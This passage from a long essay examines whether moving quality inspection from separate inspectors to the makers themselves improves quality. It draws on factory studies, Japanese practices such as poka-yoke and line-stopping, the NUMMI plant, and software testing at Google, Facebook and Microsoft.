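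Findings from 29 workers in one department may also not apply to workers in general. In a study of 470 workers published in 1965, Turner and Lawrence found that those with more complex jobs were absent less often. But only workers in small towns were more satisfied with complex jobs, while workers in cities tended to prefer simple ones. Some people may welcome responsibility for their own quality, and others may see it as extra work.

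### Whole jobs and idle time

In the 1960s several companies replaced assembly lines with individual stations. Kilbridge studied some of these changes, and his definition of an enlarged job included more varied tasks, more freedom over pace and method, and responsibility for checking quality. He justified one of the changes by its cost savings alone, which came mainly from less idle time.

An assembly line wastes time because its tasks rarely take equally long. Suppose a product needs three tasks of 40, 50 and 60 seconds, with one worker on each. The line can finish a unit only every 60 seconds, so the company pays for 180 seconds of labour to get 150 seconds of work. One worker doing all three tasks at the same speed would need 150 seconds, and could spend another 30 seconds checking each unit without raising the labour cost above the line's.

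This reason for self-inspection does not depend on anyone's attitude. It also complicates the evidence. A factory that moves to individual stations can record higher output and fewer defects because its workers have time to check what they made, even if they are no more conscientious than before. The saving disappears if people are much slower at three tasks than at one, which may be why Marks's workers started below the standard.

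Writers on management also valued the new arrangement for the control it gave managers. Tuggle's 1969 list of its advantages included a simple way to trace rejected units to workers who needed more training. Tracing could improve quality through feedback, if workers learned what had gone wrong, or through fear of being identified. Individual stations give workers more freedom over the job but also make poor results harder to hide.

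Few large companies adopted job enlargement. Schoderbek and Reif surveyed 276 firms from the 1965 Fortune list of the 500 largest American industrial companies, and more than 80 percent of those that replied had never used it. Clowe interviewed people at several companies and similarly found that most accepted the principles but did not apply them, because of difficulties both real and imagined.

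### Defects that workers hide

Clowe does not say who counted the defects in Marks's last six days. If the count relied on workers reporting defects in their own units, some of the fall could be due to faults they did not report. The same problem affects any factory that judges workers by the number of parts an inspector rejects.

Hiding a defect differs from carelessness because the worker has checked the part, noticed the fault and chosen not to answer for it. Careless work raises the first-pass defect rate, while hiding defects lowers the catch rate.

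Suppose 20 parts in every 1,000 are defective and inspectors catch 16 of them. Workers then learn to disguise 10 of the 20 so well that no inspector finds them, and the inspectors catch 8 of the other 10. The workers make as many defects as before, but 12 now reach users instead of 4. Because rejections have halved, a manager who relied on the factory's records would conclude that the workers had become more careful.

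Hiding defects cannot by itself raise the number that reach users above the 20 that would reach them with no inspection, but it can make the hidden defects more dangerous. A worker who forces a badly fitting part into place may weaken it. With no inspector to satisfy, the worker might have left the bad fit where the next person could see it. In this example, users would be worse off than with no inspection if a hidden defect did more than 1.8 times the harm of an ordinary one. The earlier condition for the finished product to get worse would miss this because it counts all defects equally.

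*Crime and Punishment in the Factory* (Bensman and Gerver, 1963) helps explain how workers can break the rules of good work without being indifferent to it. It is a participant study of how one rule of workmanship was violated in an aircraft plant. Many sociologists at the time explained such behaviour as a rejection of an organisation's norms, or as a conflict between its ends and the means it allowed. Bensman and Gerver objected that this treats the organisation as if it had ends of its own. They argued that rules express how people in an organisation deal with one another under a particular system of authority, that breaking a rule is another of these dealings, and that the people involved have several ends at once.

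A broken rule is therefore poor evidence that workers in a plant with inspectors have lost ownership of quality. A worker may want the aircraft to be sound, but also want to finish on time and stay on good terms with a foreman who needs the part. If these aims conflict, the worker may break the rule and still believe that the part is good enough. That belief may be wrong, since the rule may guard against a weakness that nobody at the bench can see. But urging the worker to take more pride in the work would not help much, because the worker already thinks it is sound.

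Of the four explanations, pressure for output is the closest to Bensman and Gerver's account, which focuses on the demands that other people make on the worker. The account barely covers shifted costs or lost feedback. Bensman and Gerver studied one rule in one organisation, so their work cannot show whether workers would have broken the rule less often, or made fewer defects, without inspection.

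## Japanese factories give checking back to the makers, 1950 to 1990

Marks let workers inspect their own assemblies for eight days. Japanese manufacturers made a similar change across whole companies and kept it for decades. Their reason was commercial. After the war, firms that had supplied the military turned to civilian goods and found that foreign buyers considered Japanese products shoddy.

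Juran's *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States-Part 2* describes how Japanese companies worked together on quality through the business federation Keidanren and the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers. They sent teams to study foreign factories, translated foreign writing on quality and invited lecturers. Deming came in 1950 to teach statistical methods, and Juran followed in 1954 with a course for managers. The companies then trained engineers and workers in statistics, and managers at every level in quality management. Senior managers led the work in person and put quality goals in the business plan. The companies also set up quality circles, small groups of workers who met to find and remove the causes of defects.

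American companies also faced complaints about quality, and most gave the separate department more power. Juran writes that the chief inspector came under a new quality control manager, whose successors typically reported to the vice president for manufacturing. Only that department's staff were trained in managing quality.

Juran did not think that his and Deming's lectures caused the Japanese change. They gave them in other countries too, none of which improved comparably, so he credited the Japanese managers. His argument is easier to believe because it runs against his own interest. It also means that who did the inspecting was only one of many things these managers were changing.

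### Production answers for quality

Kaoru Ishikawa, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, argued in *What Is Total Quality Control?* (English edition, 1985) that the production division must be responsible for quality and that an inspection division cannot take on that responsibility for it. A company that relies on inspectors pays for people who make nothing. Its workers hear about their mistakes too late to learn much from them. Repaired goods tend to break down sooner than goods made properly the first time, and some properties can't be inspected without destroying the item.

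Most of these reasons would hold even if inspectors had no effect on how carefully anyone worked. Ishikawa's other advice, to treat the next process as your customer, bears more directly on ownership. Unlike Juran's craftsman, a worker in the middle of a long production line never meets the buyer, but does know the person at the next station.

### Stopping the line

Toyota built the same idea into the assembly line. A worker who sees something wrong pulls a cord or presses a button, and a team leader comes to help. If they cannot fix the problem before the car leaves the station, the line stops. Toyota calls this principle *jidoka*. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) quotes Kan Higashi, president of Toyota's joint venture in California, as saying that nobody should be able to pass a defect on to the next person.

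Stopping the line to mend a single car uses a lot of labour. Suppose that 400 people work on a line and a one-minute stop leaves all of them idle. The stop loses 400 minutes of labour, while a repairer at the end of the line could have fixed the car in 60. Stopping saves labour only if it leads someone to the cause and so prevents the same fault in at least six more cars. The practice therefore makes sense only for a company that expects to trace causes.

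MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, credit the Toyota engineer Taiichi Ohno with treating disruptions as a chance to learn. Toyota cut its stocks of parts for the same reason, because a large stock lets a plant put off dealing with a problem. In a plant that builds a car a minute for 16 hours a day, a press might start turning out panels with a crack that shows only when somebody fits them. With two hours of stock, about 120 panels are bad by the time anyone notices. With two days of stock the number is about 1,900, and with three weeks over 14,000. According to Adler, Toyota's Takaoka plant held about two hours of parts and the California plant about two days, while General Motors had designed its plants to hold several weeks' worth.

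A plant with low stocks and hardly any room for repairs also needs workers who can spot a bad part before they use it. MacDuffie and Krafcik argue that this requires companies to move responsibility for inspection from specialists to production workers and to train those workers for it.

### Shingo's kinds of inspection

Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who advised Toyota, classified inspections by what happens to the information they produce. *Informative Inspection and Daily Work* (2017) describes the three kinds, which he set out in a book published in English in 1986. Judgment inspection sorts good products from bad to keep the bad ones from reaching customers. Informative inspection reports defects to the process that produced them. Source inspection looks for mistakes or wrong conditions before they produce defects. Shingo subdivided informative inspection by who does the checking.

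| Kind of check | Who checks, and when | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment inspection | An inspector, after the work is done | Repair or scrap |
| Informative, by control chart | Someone who measures samples during production | An adjustment to the process |
| Informative, by successive check | The next worker, before adding anything | The piece goes back to its maker |
| Informative, by self-check | The maker, before handing the piece on | The maker corrects it |
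| Source inspection | The maker or a device, before or during the operation | Correction before any defect exists |

The departments that Juran described did mostly judgment inspection, which can go with the attitude that Deming complained of. In a piece by Ralston, Butler and Plenert for the Shingo Institute, a practitioner remembers an aerospace plant where retired employees came back to pick out the bad parts. The attitude there was that workers need not worry about making a bad part, because final inspection would catch it. This matches almost exactly the claim that separate inspection makes workers care less about quality, but it is one person's memory in a piece that recommends the opposite method.

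Gilbreth's inspector had already practiced informative inspection by reporting on the first piece of each job. Shingo wanted the report to come sooner and on every piece. *A Brief Tutorial*, a guide to mistake-proofing, explains that he developed successive checks after seeing that quality improves faster when feedback comes faster. A self-check can also miss errors that come from the maker's misunderstanding of the job, which the next worker is less likely to share.

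Shingo claimed that successive checks always cut defects to between a fifth and a tenth of their old level. It is hard to believe that they always worked this well, and Shingo was promoting his own method. Still, defects in Marks's experiment fell to a quarter, which is not far outside Shingo's range. Shingo's figure is ambiguous in the same way as Marks's, because a successive check both catches mistakes and discourages them.

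### A machine that waits for the nut

Shingo wanted to combine source inspection with *poka-yoke*, his term for devices that prevent a mistake or stop it from becoming a defect. *A Brief Tutorial* describes one that stops a machine from running unless a nut is in place.

In a hypothetical shop, a worker sets a nut on a pin, lays a steel bracket over it and presses a button to make a machine weld the nut to the bracket. He makes 2,000 brackets a day and forgets the nut on 4 of them. The machine runs anyway, and those 4 go into the bin with the rest.

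Suppose a worker forgets the nut on 4 brackets a day. An inspector who catches 80 percent of defects at the end of the day will find about 3 of them, and there will be 4 more the following day. If the next worker has to drive a bolt into the nut, he will notice that it is missing as soon as he picks up the bracket, and can hand the bracket back while the first worker still remembers what he was doing. A self-check might work as well, but a worker distracted enough to forget the nut may be too distracted to look for it.

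Now the shop adds an electrical contact that closes only when a nut sits on the pin, and the start button does nothing until it closes. When the machine doesn't move, the worker adds the nut and presses again. He still forgets 4 times a day, but every bracket leaves with a nut. If each missing nut used to cost $20 to repair, a $100 device pays for itself on the second day. Shingo's *Zero Quality Control* gives 112 examples of such devices, most of which cost less than $100. A factory needs many of them because each prevents only a few kinds of defect. This contact can't detect a weak weld or a nut with the wrong thread.

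The device works without the worker caring more about brackets, and he may come to care less. Suppose he gets used to the machine catching his mistakes and starts to forget the nut 12 times a day instead of 4. This makes no difference while the contact works, but on a day when it sticks shut, all 12 bad brackets go through. Because he makes three times as many mistakes, the shop ends up worse off than with no device only if the contact is stuck more than a third of the time. This is the earlier condition for inspection to make the product worse, with the contact in the inspector's place. A simple contact that somebody tests every morning will be stuck far less often than that.

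### Two inspectors on the same item

In *Out of the Crisis*, Deming warned that two inspectors who both check every item can be less reliable than one, because each depends on the other to do the job and neither takes full responsibility for it.

Deming's claim holds only if inspectors slacken a lot when they work in pairs. If one inspector working alone misses 20 percent of defects, and two work independently and just as hard, only 4 percent of defects will get past both. The pair does worse than the single inspector only if each starts to miss more than about 45 percent, since 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.2. In Cheng's borderline case, two checkers did exactly as well as one, so Deming's inspectors would have to slacken even more than Cheng's did. They would not have to slacken as much if both tended to overlook the same defects, such as faint scratches, because the second inspector would then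 add little even at full effort.

Taylor's over-inspectors re-checked too few bicycle balls for the first inspectors to rely on the second check. Deming's warning applies best when both people check every item and each knows the other will.

Shingo's successive checks fit that description closely, since the next worker looks at every piece and the maker knows it. The arrangement may still work because a bad piece comes straight back to the person who made it, in front of a colleague who is waiting for it. The maker loses time and is embarrassed, much as the parts maker in the earlier example lost money through the repair charge.

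### Room air conditioners in two countries

David Garvin of Harvard Business School compared American and Japanese plants that made room air conditioners on assembly lines with similar layouts. During 1981 and 1982 he visited almost every American plant in the industry, and he also went to Japan. *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market*, published in the Christian Science Monitor in August 1983, reported a median of 63.5 assembly-line defects per 100 units in the American plants and less than one in the Japanese plants. American units also needed almost 17 times as many service calls in the first year of warranty. Garvin published the results in the *Harvard Business Review* shortly afterward.

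American manufacturers objected. Irwin Hersh of Emerson Quiet Kool said that companies defined defects differently and that his counted dots in the paint and crooked labels. Differing definitions can explain only part of the gap. If four in five American defects were blemishes that a Japanese plant would have ignored, the Americans would still have had 12.7 defects per 100, more than 12 times the Japanese figure. Customers are also unlikely to call a repairman about a crooked label, so the service calls help check the factory counts.

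American plants had at least 63 times the Japanese rate of defects on the line, but only 17 times the rate of service calls. If both counts covered the same faults, American inspection and repair would have removed a larger share of them than the Japanese plants did, though buyers of American units would still have received far more. The counts are not the same, because service calls include design weaknesses that no inspector could see on a new unit. But the pattern is what one would expect if American inspectors were doing useful work on a much worse product.

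Garvin found that Japanese plants reviewed their defect data every day, while the best American company did so ten times a month. Reports from Japanese repair staff were detailed and reached the factory in a week to a month, whereas the American reports were vague and took a month to a year.

He also asked people in the plants what mattered most, and in 1986 he published a study of the supervisors' attitudes. According to the Monitor's early account, assembly-line supervisors at most of the Japanese plants believed quality was the top priority, while most American supervisors said it was meeting the production schedule. The American answer fits Juran's account of Hawthorne more than fifty years earlier. It also supports pressure for output as an explanation, although supervisors' stated priorities may not match what they do when a schedule is tight.

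Workers hear about priorities mostly from their supervisor. If the supervisor wants output, giving workers an inspection checklist will not achieve much. Flower (1990), introducing an interview with Garvin, writes that exhaustive testing had not guaranteed quality, while how a factory handled layoffs and seniority, and the length of its production runs, made a big difference. These factors could affect defects without changing anyone's sense of responsibility, since layoffs can move people into jobs they don't know and short runs require frequent set-up changes.

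### The same workers in a different plant

A car plant in Fremont, California, comes closer to a test, because most of its workers under Toyota had also worked there under General Motors. General Motors closed the plant in 1982, when absenteeism was 20 to 25 percent and the union had more than 700 grievances outstanding. It reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture that Toyota ran. Over 20 months NUMMI hired 2,200 hourly workers, about 85 percent of them from the old plant, including all the union's officers.

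Bill Borton, who managed the department that pressed body panels, told Adler that NUMMI had no inspectors on his production line and no separate repair area. Everyone was allowed to repair parts. He said scrap was 0.2 percent, compared with 3 or 4 percent in a typical General Motors plant. Nine people still carried out periodic inspections.

In 1986 John Krafcik, a former quality control engineer at NUMMI, compared it with the old Fremont plant, the General Motors plant at Framingham, Massachusetts, and Takaoka, the Japanese plant that NUMMI had copied. Adler reproduces his figures. The corrected hours allow for differences in welding, automation, car size, options and rest breaks. The reliability index comes from *Consumer Reports*, and a higher score is better.

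| Plant | Hourly workers' time per car, hours | The same, corrected | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham | 36.1 | 26.2 | 2.1–3.0 |
| GM Fremont (1978) | 38.2 | 24.2 | 2.6–3.0 |
| NUMMI | 17.5 | 16.3 | 3.6–3.8 |
| Toyota Takaoka | 15.5 | 15.5 | 3.8–4.0 |

Before correction for differences in the car and equipment, NUMMI needed 20.7 fewer hours of hourly labour per car than the old plant. After correction it needed 7.9 fewer, so those differences accounted for more than 60 percent of the apparent gain. Krafcik did not correct the reliability index in the same way, and the size of the labour correction is a reason to treat the gap in reliability with care.

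NUMMI shows that Toyota's results did not depend on Japanese workers, or on replacing the workers General Motors had found difficult. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Manufacturing Innovation* reports that Nissan's plant in Tennessee and Honda's in Ohio also had higher productivity and quality than American factories.

### What else changed at Fremont

NUMMI's first car, the Chevrolet Nova, was a renamed Toyota Corolla. Adler thinks the car's design cannot fully explain NUMMI's performance, because the plant performed nearly as well as Takaoka. This argument is weak because Takaoka also built cars designed by Toyota, so we would expect the two plants to perform similarly if design were very important.

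Surveys by J.D. Power, a market research firm, are a better test of design and suppliers. They count the problems owners report within 90 days of purchase.

| Year | NUMMI, problems per 100 cars | Average for the US market |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 117 | 151 |
| 1990 | 145 | 142 |
| 1991 | 117 | 140 |

By 1990 the Prizm had replaced the Nova, and NUMMI had taken on several new American suppliers, some of whose parts needed more work. Problems rose by 28 per 100 cars, and NUMMI went from 34 fewer problems per 100 cars than average to slightly more than average. Adler describes no change in who inspected, so the change of model and suppliers was enough to erase the plant's advantage for a year.

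Workers also had new reasons to take care. At the end of 1983, about 40 percent of those laid off from Fremont were still unemployed, and those who had found jobs in other industries had taken pay cuts averaging about 40 percent. Carlos Romero, who worked on the assembly line, told Adler that managers played on the fear of another closure. George Nano, the union's bargaining chairman, replied that many other plants had closed and laid people off without improving like this, because their managers had kept working the same way.

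NUMMI's selection of workers probably explains little, although the company tested applicants for three days. It rejected 78 percent of the early hourly applicants but accepted most of them in later rounds, and it rehired well-known union militants. Training is a more likely explanation. About 450 team and group leaders spent three weeks at Takaoka, in the classroom and on the job, before they trained everyone else.

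The company also promised to avoid layoffs. By 1988 the plant was running at less than 60 percent of capacity, and managers moved surplus workers into training and improvement projects instead of dismissing them. Such a promise makes it less risky for workers to report that a job wastes time or to stop the line over a fault. Mark Hogan, a senior manager from General Motors, thought the promise crucial for this reason. He said that managers at General Motors easily slipped into ordering people to get on with the job because there was a schedule to meet.

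NUMMI regulated work more tightly than the old plant had, down to the second, which counts against the claim by Taylor's critics that narrow jobs and detailed instructions made workers careless. The difference was that teams of workers at NUMMI wrote the standards and were expected to improve them. The old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers for this, and NUMMI had none. Volvo's plant at Uddevalla in Sweden let small teams build whole cars. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*, Adler and Cole put Uddevalla at 40 hours a car against 21 at NUMMI, and judge that its quality did not come close to NUMMI's either. Workers can apparently take responsibility for quality without having a whole product to be proud of, so Marks's result should be read a little differently.

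NUMMI's process ended with inspection, and the plant had quality control staff. Japanese carmakers also kept a final inspection of finished cars, which was the subject of a scandal at Nissan in 2017. The companies in these comparisons moved much of the checking to production workers but kept inspecting afterward, so the comparisons don't show what happens when a company removes inspection and changes nothing else.

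### Sixty-two car plants

A comparison of many plants can account for some of these other causes. MacDuffie and Krafcik studied 62 plants around the world that built mass-market cars, using data from 1989 and 1990. They measured quality by counting only the defects that an assembly plant can control. MacDuffie and Pil explain in *The International Assembly Plant Study* that this includes squeaks, water leaks and poor paint, but excludes engine and transmission faults that come from designers or suppliers.

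MacDuffie and Krafcik scored each plant on an index of how closely its organisation resembled Toyota's. Half of the index covered stocks of parts and space for repairs, and the other half averaged ten measures of how the plant treated its workers. These measures included teams, job rotation, suggestions, training, pay, hiring, status barriers, and how much of the inspection and statistical control was done by production workers.

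Among highly automated plants, those that scored above average on the index had 49 defects per 100 cars and the others had 79. Among less automated plants the figures were 73 and 104, although very few of these plants had high scores. At both levels of automation, plants organised like Toyota's had about 30 fewer defects per 100 cars. MacDuffie and Krafcik calculate that the index accounts for about 36 percent of the variation in quality between plants.

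The 36 percent figure is for the whole index, so it doesn't show how much inspection by workers contributed. MacDuffie (1995) argues in *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance* that this contribution can't be separated out, because such practices improve performance as a bundle and not individually. This is plausible for inspection, since a worker who is allowed to check his own parts gains very little if he lacks the training and time to do it and the authority to stop the line.

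The cause may also run the other way. Only a plant that makes few defects can do without inspectors on the line. Plants with good designs and stable equipment would then hand inspection to their workers because quality was already high, and the survey would show the same correlation. MacDuffie and Krafcik compared plants in a single period, so they could not tell whether high quality or worker inspection came first.

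### How much to credit to who inspects

No study of these factories isolated the effect of moving inspection, so any figure is a rough bound. The closest measurement of how much makers' carelessness can matter comes from the Fujian bonus experiment, where a bonus for quantity nearly doubled the defect rate among workers on flat wages. A generous assumption is that a separate inspection department also doubles the defects that makers hand over.

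If separate inspection departments doubled defects, that would still leave most of the gap in air conditioners unexplained. Halving 63.5 defects leaves about 32, compared with less than one in Japan. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling accounts for about a sixth of the gap. Inspection departments would have to multiply defects more than sixtyfold to explain all of it.

The gaps between car plants are much smaller. The least automated traditional plants had about twice as many defects as the best group. Who inspects could account for that whole gap if it can double defects, but several other factors could too. Automation alone was associated with about 25 fewer defects per 100 cars, and NUMMI's change of model and suppliers added 28 problems in a year. The car figures are therefore consistent with who inspects having no effect, a large effect, or anything in between.

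Two people who knew these factories well thought workers' carelessness was a minor cause of quality problems. Garvin told Flower that when something went wrong on an assembly line, the worker more often lacked the right tools, parts or instructions, all of which managers control. Juran says most quality problems came from management and technology. He describes American managers of the 1980s who believed careless workers were the main cause and hired consultants to exhort them to do the job right the first time. The managers eventually gave this up, after it had caused much ill feeling. Juran sold a rival method, so he was not neutral, but the episode is the closest thing in this period to an attempt to change little besides the workers' attitude.

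Moving inspection to the makers probably explains a minority of the Japanese advantage, and much of that minority probably came from faster feedback. A worker who finds his own bad part, or gets it back from the next station a minute later, learns something he would not have learned from a rejection slip at the end of the week. He may also care more about the quality of his work. The factory comparisons cannot separate the effect of faster feedback from that of greater care, though the distinction would hardly have mattered to a manager in 1985.

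## Software moves testing from separate teams to developers, 1990s to 2020

At first, programmers at software companies checked their own work, roughly as workers in the Japanese factories eventually did. Dorothy Graham, who later helped to turn software testing into a profession, joined Bell Laboratories as a programmer and ended up in a test group by accident. In an interview, Increment's *Dorothy Graham* (2019), she recalls that programmers normally tested their own code and that a separate test group like hers, which had four members, was unusual.

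By the 1990s many software companies had a separate testing group. Testers ran the program, looked for bugs and reported them to the developers, who wrote the code and had to fix it. Some companies also let the testers decide whether the product could be released.

### Authority to stop a release

The first mistake that the testing consultant Brian Marick listed in *Classic Testing Mistakes* (1997) was the belief that the testing team is responsible for quality. Companies that held this belief often called the testers the Quality Assurance Group and gave them formal authority to prevent shipment. The group then stood between the developers and the customers, much like the central inspection departments in Juran's history.

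Marick objected that such a team can enforce a minimum level of quality but cannot improve it. He also thought that telling developers "quality is someone else's job" gave them perverse incentives. He cited Deming and Ishikawa, who held that everyone should be responsible for the quality of their own work, so his objection partly applies a belief about factories to software.

Marick's other reason for opposing the veto is that the decision to ship depends on more than the number of bugs. A competitor may be about to release a rival product, or an important customer may mind a delay more than an unreliable program. A test manager seldom knows enough about these matters to use a veto wisely. Marick added that the veto was usually weaker than it looked. Developers who believe in it may therefore rely on a safeguard that managers will override when the deadline comes.

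Marick wanted testers to estimate how buggy each part of the product was and leave the decision to the project manager. In his example, one testing effort finds 100 bugs before release, all in one part of the product, and customers later find 48 in the parts that nobody examined closely. Another effort covers the product evenly, finds 74 bugs and misses 74. The first catches 68 percent of the bugs and the second 50 percent, so a company that judged testers by their catch rate would reward the first. Marick preferred the second because the manager would know before release which part was in trouble.

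Marick also heard from someone whose organisation, which he called pathologically broken, had given developers the acceptance tests in advance. The developers wrote the program to recognise the test cases and return the right answers without doing the calculation. Like the factory workers who disguised bad parts, they were trying to pass the check.

### Hendrickson's loop

Elisabeth Hendrickson's *Better Testing, Worse Quality?* (2000) described how a company could spend more on testing and ship worse software. It tells the story of Chuck, a test manager at a small software company, and his boss Susan, a vice president.

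When Chuck arrives, there are only a handful of testers, most of them largely untrained. On Susan's instructions, he quadruples the team, trains it and sets up better test practices. The developers are delighted and assume the testers will now find all the bugs. When one developer wants more time to get her code right, her team lead tells her they are already late and should just get it into test. The testers find more bugs in the next release than in the previous two combined. Each serious bug delays the schedule, the testers still cannot catch everything, and customers complain more than before.

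The formula for when inspection makes a product worse compared inspection with none at all. Chuck's company already had some testers, so the comparison is between a low catch rate, *r*₀, and a higher one, *r*₁. More bugs escape if

*d*₁ / *d*₀ > (1 − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₁),

where *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the bugs at hand-over before and after the expansion. Suppose the old team caught 30 percent and the new one catches 60 percent. The right-hand side is then 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. Against no testing at all it would be 2.5, so expanding a test team can backfire more easily than creating one.

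| Situation (invented figures) | Bugs at hand-over | Catch rate | Found by testers | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test team | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| Large team, developers test as before | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Large team, developers test less | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| The same, with testers overwhelmed | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |

If bugs rise past 1.75 times their old level because developers stopped testing, the developers' own tests must have been catching more than 43 percent of them. That is plausible for developers who used to do most of the testing, as Chuck's did. Machinists can become less careful, but they usually can't skip a separate stage of work that was removing half their defects.

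The last row of the table accounts for the time testers spend handling bugs. A tester who works 40 hours a week and needs two hours to reproduce, report and recheck each bug has 30 hours left to look for others if there are five bugs, and 10 hours if there are 15. One of Hendrickson's warning signs of the loop is testers saying they have no time to investigate a bug.

Another of her signs, a rising bug count, is ambiguous. In the table, the testers find twice as many bugs after the expansion even if the developers have changed nothing. She recognises this and advises managers to ask whether the testers are getting better, there are more bugs to find, or both. Customer complaints help managers tell, because fewer bugs should reach customers if only the testers have changed.

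The company and people in Hendrickson's article are invented, and she gives no measurements. According to the note about her at the end, she had seen several examples of better testing leading to worse quality in more than a dozen years in software. In a talk that IT Revolution hosts online, a speaker gives a first-person version. Developers had felt responsible for testing because the test effort was so weak, but "the more they trusted me, the less testing that they did". The talk uses the same kind of diagram as Hendrickson's article, so it may not be a separate case. Her account makes it believable that the loop occurs, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

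### Two remedies for the loop

Chuck's first remedy is to put more emphasis on developers' own testing. Hendrickson points out that developers' estimates often cover only writing the code, so managers who want developers to test must schedule time for it. They must also decide who does which tests. A developer under pressure may skip her tests, assuming the test department will do them, when that department has no plans to.

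The second remedy is to make testing look scarcer. Chuck moves some testers to kinds of tests that nobody had been doing, which leaves fewer people to check the developers' work, and a backlog forms. When a development lead asks for more testers, Chuck refuses and tells him that the worse the software is when it reaches the testers, the longer it takes to get out. The lead then writes to his developers asking them to test everything thoroughly before they hand it over.

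This remedy addresses diffusion of responsibility by targeting developers' belief that someone else will catch the bugs. It also delays developers when their work is bad. Before the change, they already had to fix the bugs that testers found, much as the parts maker in the earlier example paid for his own repairs, but the large testing team had kept them from having to wait.

Reducing the test team is risky. If the smaller team catches 45 percent of bugs instead of 60, the number of bugs at hand-over has to fall by 27 percent to keep users as well off as before. If the developers let the queue grow instead, users get later and worse software. The story is invented, including its ending, in which the developers respond and everything improves. Hendrickson emphasized preventing bugs and finding them as close to the developer's desk as possible.

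### Google's web server

*Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in *Software Engineering at Google*, describes the problems that the team behind the Google Web Server, which answers search requests, had in 2005. At one point, more than 80 percent of the team's pushes (releases of new code to the live servers) contained bugs that affected users and had to be undone. The team's technical lead then required every code change to come with automated tests, which run the code and check the result against the right answer. Within a year, the number of emergency pushes had halved.

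Emergency pushes per change fell by more than the total did, because the number of code changes set a record every quarter. If changes grew by half over the year, emergency pushes per change fell by two-thirds. But the lead introduced the rule when things were going unusually badly, so some recovery was likely anyway. Bender gives no figures for teams that did not adopt the rule.

The case is also weaker evidence about separate testers than people often assume, because Google added self-checking where there had been hardly any, rather than taking testing away from a department. Bender writes that before the change, Google's teams relied on clever people to get the software right. The web server had too little checking of any kind, and a case study by IT Revolution quotes the Google engineer Mike Bland saying that the server was often a dumping ground for code from many separate teams.

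An automated test also differs from Shingo's self-checks. When a developer first writes it, it checks that developer's own work. Afterwards it runs on every change anyone makes to the same code, so for everyone else it is a later review by machine. Bender thinks sharing tests in this way is the main benefit. He points out that 100 engineers so good that each writes only one bug a month would still produce five every working day. If he is right, the web server may have improved without its developers becoming more careful.

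Google kept its testing specialists in a central organisation, which InformIT's *Introduction to Google Software Testing* calls Engineering Productivity. Their job was to make it easy for developers to test. DZone quotes James Whittaker, then a test director at Google, as writing that "it's the product teams that own quality, not testers". Google (2016) reported that the specialists who built testing tools had voted to call themselves software engineers, with 91 percent in favour, while another group kept the title of test engineer.

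### Facebook's engineers at the push

Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck reported in *Development and Deployment at Facebook* (2013) that Facebook had about 1,000 development engineers, three release engineers who ran the pushes, and no testers. Each engineer wrote tests for new code and had to support it once it was running.

The release rules made it hard to hand code over and forget it. Everyone who had contributed to a push had to be online during it. An automatic system contacted them and, at least for the daily pushes, removed the changes of anyone who did not answer. The release engineers kept a private record, known as push karma, of how often each engineer's code had caused trouble, and they examined code from engineers with bad karma more closely before accepting it.

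Under push karma, an engineer whose code kept failing got more checking and more trouble with each release. Heavier review was a consequence of careless work, like the over-inspection of Taylor's bicycle-ball inspectors, though nobody's pay depended on push karma. Engineers could also see whose work a piece of code was, because one person had made all the edits to a third of the files and two people had made all the edits to another quarter.

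Facebook had no separate department of professional testers at the end of the process, but it still checked code extensively after it was written. A second engineer read every line, tens of thousands of automatic tests ran before the weekly push, and Facebook's own staff used the new version first. Feitelson and colleagues write that the second reader motivates the author to produce good code, which is the opposite of the claim that later checks make producers less careful.

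Facebook could also tolerate more escaped bugs than a carmaker could. It released new code first to servers that only its engineers could reach, then to machines serving about 1 percent of users, and then to everyone. A bug found at the second stage did about a hundredth of the harm it would have done in a full release. Engineers could then switch the feature off or restore the old code, whereas a carmaker has to recall cars with bad brakes. Facebook still held code that affected privacy to a higher standard.

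Feitelson and colleagues conclude that individual responsibility can replace a separate testing organisation. They publish no defect rates, and two of them, Frachtenberg and Beck, worked for Facebook. A release engineer there gave a similar account in Facebook (2009). After about 20 years in the industry, he thought engineers at his previous employers had been somewhat removed from how their code reached users, while Facebook's were not. His account is useful evidence about engineers' habits, but gives little indication of how many bugs users encountered.

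### Microsoft merges two jobs

Microsoft's case is closer to the factory history because the company employed large numbers of separate testers and then stopped doing so. Dice (2014), citing Business Insider, describes program managers, developers and testers as three groups, each with its own managers. Gergely Orosz, a former developer on Microsoft's Skype products, writes in *How Big Tech does Quality Assurance (QA)* (2023) that a ratio of two developers to one tester was common at the company until about 2014. In 2012, his own team had 12 developers, six testers and a test lead.

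The testers were programmers whose job was to write automated tests. Orosz says that their presence tempted developers to hand over even unit tests, which check one small piece of code and are easiest for its author to write. Some of his colleagues thought that testers should write all of them. He argues that nobody would have raised the question without a test team, and says he saw the same debate in every team that had testers. Of the software accounts, this comes closest to an eyewitness report of the care claim, but it concerns who did the testing and includes no count of bugs.

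His next team, Skype for Web, dropped the division between developers and testers early in 2014 without announcing it. Until then, a tester had picked up each finished piece of work a day or two later and sent it back if there was a problem, so a feature could go back and forth several times. A team that ships once a month can tolerate those delays, but this one wanted to ship every day. The six developers and three testers all began writing both product code and tests, and Orosz remembers the team becoming much more productive. As with the factory benches that Kilbridge studied, the time saved was enough to justify the change, whether or not it affected anyone's sense of responsibility.

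In mid-2014 Microsoft retired the separate testing role. In July it announced 18,000 job cuts, 12,500 of them in the phone business it had bought from Nokia, and the rest included many testers. Microsoft was therefore making developers responsible for testing while losing many of the people who knew how to do it.

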